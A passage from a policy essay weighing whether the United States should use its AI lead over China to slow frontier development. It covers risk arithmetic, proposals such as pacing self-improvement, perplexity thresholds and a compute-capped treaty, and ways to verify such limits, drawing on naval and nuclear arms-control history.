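- China has a 5% chance of coming first if the companies build at once, because of theft or because someone has measured the lead wrongly. If they wait, it has a 20% chance.

If *q* is the chance that China comes first, then

total risk = (1 − *q*) × risk from the American system + *q* × risk from the Chinese system

Building at once gives 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 40%, or 21%. Waiting gives 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 40%, or 17.6%. Waiting is therefore safer for everyone in this example, and would remain so until China's chance of coming first after the wait reached about 32%. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

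| Changed assumption | Build at once | Wait six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17.6% |
| Safety work reduces the American risk only to 18% | 21% | 22.4% |
| China has a 50% chance of coming first if the companies wait | 21% | 26% |
| A Chinese system is no riskier than a hurried American one | 20% | 13.6% |
| A Chinese system that comes first counts as a catastrophe 90% of the time | 23.5% | 27.6% |
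| A shorter warning leaves a 5% risk from the Chinese system that follows | 21% | 21.1% |

The last row shows a drawback of waiting. A leader that builds at once has nine months to strengthen its defences before China has a similar system, while one that waits has only three. The United States cannot use the same months both to make its own system safer and to prepare for China's.

People who regard a Chinese victory as nearly as bad as losing control of AI (the 90% row) have much less reason to wait, even if they accept every other number. The wish to dominate, or the fear of being dominated, can therefore outweigh the argument for safety, even while both sides use the same words about staying ahead.

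The calculation so far assumes that the nine-month lead requires no special effort. Suppose instead that without such an effort the lead would be only three months, companies would hurry, and China would have a 20% chance of coming first. The total risk would then be 24%. Gaining the longer lead and using it to slow down reduces the risk to 17.6%, so the effort is worthwhile if it adds less than 6.4 percentage points of risk through war, sabotage or faster progress. If the companies gain the lead but hurry anyway, the risk is 21%, and the effort is worthwhile only if it adds less than 3 points. The case for pursuing a longer lead is therefore much weaker if the leader won't use it to slow down.

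As calculated earlier, China would have to advance at one and a half times its present pace to close a nine-month gap in six months, so a 20% chance that it would seems reasonable unless someone steals the model. Nobody can estimate as confidently how much safer six months of work would make the American system.

### Keep the lead, never slow down, or stop

President Trump and many of his supporters reject any deliberate slowdown. Leavy (2026) agrees in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The case for this view is that the lead is hard to measure, that safety work may achieve little, and that a Chinese victory might be irreversible. Each of these beliefs makes waiting look worse in the table.

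But the case also depends on hurried American systems being fairly safe. If a hurried system carried a 30% risk and six more months of work reduced it to 18%, the overall risk would be slightly lower with waiting (32.4% against 33%), even using the 90% figure for China. After the accidents of 2026, supporters of never slowing down need evidence that the danger is low, but they have mostly talked about China instead.

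Others would stop regardless of the size of the lead. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He says Amodei's 14-day hold amounts to slowing to 85 km/h, when the only sensible thing is to stop the car.

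A permanent American ban is the right response if six months of safety work would hardly reduce the risk, because careful companies would then cause the same disaster a little later. But China could also build dangerous AI. With the example's numbers, the risk would rise to 40% if the United States stopped for good and China carried on. A ban would reduce the danger only if China also stopped or could not build such AI alone. There is also a moral case for stopping, since no one is entitled to do something terrible just because someone else may do it otherwise.

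Lifland's position is less absolute. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as he could without losing the race, and use the remaining lead for safety research.

Amodei wants to keep the lead but use part of it to slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* supports his view that this is feasible, for the reasons given earlier. His approach is also the safest of the three courses with the example's original numbers, as long as China carries on. But his rule that American companies may slow down only as far as their lead allows sets a maximum slowdown but no minimum, so a company that gave up a single day of its lead would comply.

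## Limits that both countries could accept and check

An agreement with China would loosen Amodei's rule, because American companies could slow down by more than their lead if Chinese companies slowed down too. China's willingness to sign would depend on how the limit affected the gap between the two countries. The United States would decide whether to trust China's commitment based on what inspectors could check.

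### From warnings to a joint halt

The table orders the forms of cooperation from the least restraint to the most.

| Form of cooperation | What each country gives up | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about incidents | Some secrecy about accidents | Preserves it |
| Shared testing methods | Some knowledge of dangerous abilities | Preserves nearly all of it |
| Limits on use | Particular applications, such as AI help with biological weapons | Preserves it, but makes it irrelevant to the banned use |
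| A speed limit | Months of progress | Preserves it if China works alone, shrinks it if China copies |
| A ceiling on ability | Everything above the ceiling | Ends the lead in models once China reaches the ceiling |
| A joint halt | All further progress at the frontier | Freezes it, and makes it irrelevant to who builds superintelligence first |

Warnings and shared tests are the closest to happening. Bessent said in November that the two governments would use their talks in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other and how to share ways of testing advanced systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The channel for reporting incidents was not yet working, and senior officials still had to contact one another directly. Sharing tests puts the leading country at a slight disadvantage, because a test of whether a model can help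 make a dangerous virus also reveals which steps the testers think are hard. The governments could share the procedure and keep the questions secret.

Limits on use are harder to check, since people can use the same model to plan vaccine research or an attack. The Perry World House collection describes traditional arms control as ill-suited to human-level AI for reasons like this. One of its alternatives is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications.

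The effect of a speed limit on the American lead depends on whether China does its own research or copies American models. Suppose China is seven months behind and both countries halve their pace. If China does its own research, the gap in ability stays the same, and China takes 14 months instead of seven to reach today's American level. But if China mostly copies, and each copy still takes seven months, American companies make half as much progress before the copy appears, so the gap in ability halves. Washington would therefore have good reason to demand an end to unauthorised distillation as part of any speed limit.

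A ceiling on models' ability, by contrast, would stop the leader first and let the follower catch up. The United States could still run more copies of its models, because the ceiling would not reduce its advantage in compute.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's plan for China has four levels, rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he thinks agreement on a full pause is "unlikely".

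Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones, which would be a domestic version of the speed limit. A government agency could extend the wait considerably. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he compares the mechanism to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. China could adopt the same rule without admitting that it is behind.

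The delay would add up over several generations of models. Häggström assumes that a self-improving AI would need six more generations to become extremely dangerous, which he considers optimistic. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. These are upper limits, because companies could keep doing research with their older models. Lifland's group accounts for this and expects the longer wait to delay the milestones it studied by only two to five months.

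Amodei models the speed limit on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which led to a 1972 agreement that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers. Each government could count the other's launchers by satellite, and both promised not to hide them. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can't detect self-improvement, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. That is true of satellites, but the objection doesn't address what inspectors inside the building could learn.

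SALT also shows how competition moves to whatever an agreement leaves out. It limited launchers but not warheads, so both countries added thousands of warheads by putting several on each missile.

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, an essay on LessWrong, favours limits set in calendar time because outsiders can easily observe them. This is true of a minimum interval between releases, but not of Amodei's wait, which restricts what a company does with a model internally, often before the public knows the model exists.

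### Thresholds based on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on models' ability instead of time. Developers would agree not to cross certain thresholds until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over a long text

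log-perplexity = the average of −ln(*p*)

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69. Lower figures mean better predictions.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the log-perplexity figures OpenAI published and the abilities that appeared at each level. The middle column converts the log-perplexity figures to perplexity.

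| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki expects new abilities in the last of these ranges but doesn't know what they will be. A limit just above 0.70 would therefore be an obvious place to begin, though PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he set no first limit or date. His example of a milestone that would let developers go further is a successor to the programs that now monitor a model's written reasoning. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026)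 notes that he did not settle how to measure such a milestone or who would verify it.

Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes him acknowledging the measure's weaknesses. Developers test on different texts, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near it a tiny improvement could mean a large jump in intelligence. Most seriously, teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity.

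Inspectors could compare models' perplexity by using their own unpublished text and scoring every model per character, since models divide text into tokens differently. But they could not be sure that a company had shown them its best model. Because reasoning doesn't affect the score, a company could also stay at the threshold while improving its models through later training, which now takes far more compute than pretraining. Perplexity might serve as one of several warning signs, but an agreement that relied on it alone would miss much of what makes the models of 2026 dangerous.

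### Tiers of risk

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a similar idea in broader terms on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. They called for flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence may become. A company would have to prove that it had protected itself against the risks of one tier before moving to the next, and the first test would be whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. They wrote that OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence than lose human control by creating it. UA.News notes that they did not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

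CICIR, the think tank linked to China's ministry of state security, has suggested sorting AI risks into levels, an idea similar to graded limits. If the two governments agreed on the levels, they could attach a different duty to each, such as a warning at a low level and a halt at a high one. They would first need common definitions, and they have not yet agreed even on what counts as an incident.

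### A draft agreement for a halt

Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition with the following rules.

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need monitoring. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, so the cap is about a twentieth of what OpenAI used for a model it released in 2023.
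- Owners must register any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s and keep it in a monitored building.
- Governments ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

People could keep using existing models. The chip rule supports the training rule because a group with too few chips to require registration could not quickly exceed the training cap. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

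In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher compares the plan to American and Soviet arms control and to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons and tried to stop others from getting them. MIRI's training cap would treat the two leading countries alike, though American companies would keep their better existing models and their larger supply of chips to run them on. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet, but theirs is the only one of these proposals that begins with quantities inspectors could check.

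### Counting chips and finding buildings

A country can do some checking alone, with satellites and spies, but needs the other country's permission for the rest. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) uses this division to introduce verification methods to the public.

Verification would start with advanced chips, because few factories can make them. Manufacturers and sellers would report every chip, owners would declare where each one is, and inspectors would compare the lists. This would show the most training a country could do, but it would miss smuggled chips and any production that a government concealed. Sales records exist today, but neither country has a complete register of the chips already installed.

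The next table estimates how many hidden H100s it would take to finish a training run in six months. It assumes that the chips run at 40% of their maximum speed and that each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Size of run, in operations | H100s needed | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (MIRI's cap) | 160 | 0.2 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 1,600 | 2 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 16,000 | 22 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | 160,000 | 220 megawatts |

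A 220-megawatt data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and has cooling equipment that satellites can photograph, while a 2-megawatt one fits inside an ordinary warehouse. The smuggling cases suggest that the middle rows of the table are the main worry. If the servers in the Supermicro case cost about $40,000 per chip, they contained more than 60,000 chips, enough for a run of about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. Chip counts can therefore support a limit on the very largest runs fairly soon, but not yet one as low as MIRI's.

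Inspectors inside a declared data centre can count its chips and see how they are connected. Training a large model in the usual way needs very fast links between thousands of chips, so removing those links would make training much harder while leaving the chips able to serve customers. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. They checked what left the factory and did not need to see everything inside. Counting chips requires no new technology, but neither government has given the other's inspectors any right to enter.

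### Telling training from ordinary use

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a four-step method.

1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model weights it is holding.
2. The developer keeps a full record of its training, including the data and saved versions of the model.
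3. Inspectors choose chips at random and check that their fingerprints match the record.
4. They repeat small parts of the training to confirm that the declared data really produces the declared weights.

Random checks are a powerful way to detect forbidden runs on declared chips, but they can't detect runs on chips missing from the list. If a country uses 1% of its declared chips for a forbidden run and inspectors examine 300 randomly chosen declared chips, the chance that they find at least one chip used in the run is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

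They also work best for pretraining. In reinforcement learning, most of the computing time goes to running the model on tasks, which looks much like running it for customers. To tell the two apart, inspectors would have to examine the tasks and find out whether anyone used the results to change the model.

None of this is ready for use between rivals. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) identified six approaches, including security features inside chips, separate devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers. They concluded that together these could eventually be enough, but that nobody had yet built or thoroughly tested many of the technologies. Both countries would also have to trust the equipment. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in a chip it sold to China, so Beijing would be unlikely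 to accept an American monitoring feature that it could not examine. Separate devices that engineers from both countries design and take apart would be easier to accept.

### People inside the laboratories

Embedded evaluators can see what outside devices cannot detect, such as whether a company really waits before using a new model for research. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's claim that they can check training, operations and safeguards "at the level of nuts and bolts". He also told CBS that evaluators could report what pace they can keep up with, which might help set the speed limit, as 龙 reports in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*. That would define a speed limit in practical terms even though nobody can measure self-improvement directly. For example, if evaluators needed 60 days to examine a new model properly, the company would wait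 60 days.

The method is available now, but thezvi describes incomplete access that limits what evaluators can see. They would miss a project the company runs elsewhere or a state laboratory they don't know about.

An evaluator with the access of an Anthropic employee would learn enough to help a Chinese competitor catch up, so Washington won't admit Chinese evaluators, and Beijing has similar reasons to refuse American ones. Each country could instead appoint its own evaluators and let the other country's experts question them. This would make cheating harder, because more people would have to lie, but it would not convince a government that expects the other government to control the evaluators it appoints.

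### Research that needs few chips

Better algorithms are the hardest thing to limit. If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls fourfold each year, as Amodei estimates, models could keep improving under a fixed cap on training compute. After three years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 6.4 × 10²⁵ today, about three times what GPT-4 used. To hold ability constant, the two governments would have to lower the cap fourfold every year, until even training runs too small for any inspector to find would exceed it. MIRI's agreement bans some research for this reason.

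A ban on research is hard to check, because a good idea can come from a few people testing small models on ordinary computers. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and for about two decades after signing it the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. An AI project could be much smaller. Interviews with leading researchers and rewards for whistleblowers would help, but a determined government could isolate its scientists.

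The problem may be less severe than the fourfold figure suggests, since today's progress depends on large experiments. Parrack's rule of thumb was that research speed varies with the square root of compute. Nobody has shown that the rule holds at much lower levels of compute, but if it did, researchers with a hundredth of today's compute would work at a tenth of today's speed. Three years of their work would then improve efficiency about 1.5-fold instead of 64-fold. AI systems that do research could speed this up, but they need chips too. Limits on compute would therefore slow the search for better algorithms without stopping it, so an agreement would need regular revision.

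### A fixed ratio or equal caps

Even with perfect inspections, the two countries would still have to agree on how much compute each may have. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, asks whether Beijing would pause while American companies held a lead, and whether Washington would accept a freeze it could not confirm. Freezing compute at current levels would require China to agree to remain second, while equal totals would require the United States to switch off eight of every nine units it owns.

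The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that a fixed ratio can limit an arms buildup. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, and Japan could keep 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted lower limits. With a few exceptions, the five countries stopped building such ships for ten years.

Japan had wanted 70% of American strength and settled for 60%. American codebreakers were reading the telegrams to Japan's delegation and knew the delegation could go that low. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific. Japan's chief negotiator, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, also understood that without a treaty, American shipyards could outbuild Japan's by far more than five to three.

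The limits on battleships held for more than a decade, largely because nobody can build one secretly. Countries competed in cruisers instead, since the 1922 treaty limited each one to 10,000 tons but didn't limit how many they could build. The London Naval Treaty closed that gap in 1930 and extended the pause in battleship construction to 1936. Meanwhile, Japan built cruisers that were secretly over the weight limit. The 1922 treaty had also let countries convert some unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers, and two that Japan converted, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

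Many Japanese officers had always found the ratio humiliating. Their view prevailed after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and quarrelled with the Western powers. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits expired two years later. In 1937 Japan began building *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice the size the treaty had allowed.

If an AI agreement limits only the largest training runs, companies will likewise put more effort into later stages of training and better algorithms, and one of those may turn out to matter more than the runs it limits. A ratio of 9 to 1, roughly today's ratio in compute, would also be far more humiliating than 5 to 3.

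But a frozen ratio can benefit the country that is behind. If Chinese chip output stays at 4% of American output, the American advantage in the earlier calculation grows from 9:1 to 19:1 in five years, so China would gain from a freeze. If Chinese output rises to a third of American output, the advantage falls to 3.4:1, so the United States would gain. The two governments are least likely to agree to a freeze while each is confident about its own chip production.

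*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* makes a similar argument from SALT, in which the Soviet Union accepted a small American advantage because it feared losing an unlimited race. But each country was ahead in some weapons. The 1972 agreement left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based missile launchers and the United States with about 1,050, which the United States could accept because it led in bombers and in missiles with several warheads.

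A workable bargain on AI might also be unequal in more than one way. Both countries could accept the same cap on the size of a training run, low enough for Chinese companies to reach, while the United States kept its larger stock of chips. China would then be able to match the best American models, but the United States could still run many more copies. Just as it once offered Japan a promise about bases, Washington could also offer China licences to rent compute, which it could withdraw if China cheated.

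Any agreement would need to include other countries, or companies would move their training abroad. The blog Continuations proposes inviting them to join a treaty and letting them build more data centres for their own populations. That would make membership attractive, but inspectors would have more sites to monitor.

### Have the two governments gone as far as they can?

Chris McGuire thinks they may be close to their limit, and President Trump's remarks after the September summit are strong evidence for this view. Trump said the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and would neither put on the brakes nor open up its technology, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If Trump believes this, he has little reason to accept a cap that would let China catch up.

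Beijing has also been reluctant to agree to safeguards. In an interview quoted in ChinaTalk's *Seeing Xi + APEC Readout Deep Read*, Michèle Flournoy, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Obama, recalled that Chinese officers refused to discuss military hotlines even when relations were better. They asked for concessions in return and argued that safeguards would encourage the United States to take more risks. Given these objections to hotlines, Beijing is unlikely to welcome inspectors.

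Yet Beijing has now agreed to a channel for AI incidents and to a memorandum on military crisis communication, so its position can change. In a model by Roussel and colleagues, the leader sometimes pauses while the laggard races. The New Indian Express concludes from the model that this pattern ends when the laggard comes to believe a catastrophe would be more damaging, and that taking away its chips does not have the same effect. A serious accident in China, or convincing evidence about one elsewhere, could therefore make possible limits that are impossible now. The Center for American Progress argues more modestly that it would be foolish not to test whether Beijing is willing to discuss the pace of AI.

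The sceptics are right that neither government has offered to limit its own progress, and that no inspection system is ready that would justify trusting the other. Their argument is weaker if they conclude that preparation is pointless. IFP wants Washington to use the dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways of verifying them, with national AI institutes building the technical skills. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with American rules and extending them abroad later, which would let the United States test the methods on its own companies first.

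Preparation also matters because the two governments may have to negotiate a deal quickly. The Effective Altruism Forum post *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* predicts that the president will face urgent decisions about self-improving AI without years of preparation, and will use whatever tools exist. If the two governments had to negotiate next month, they could count many of the largest data centres and exchange evaluators' reports, but they could not yet verify what the chips inside were computing.
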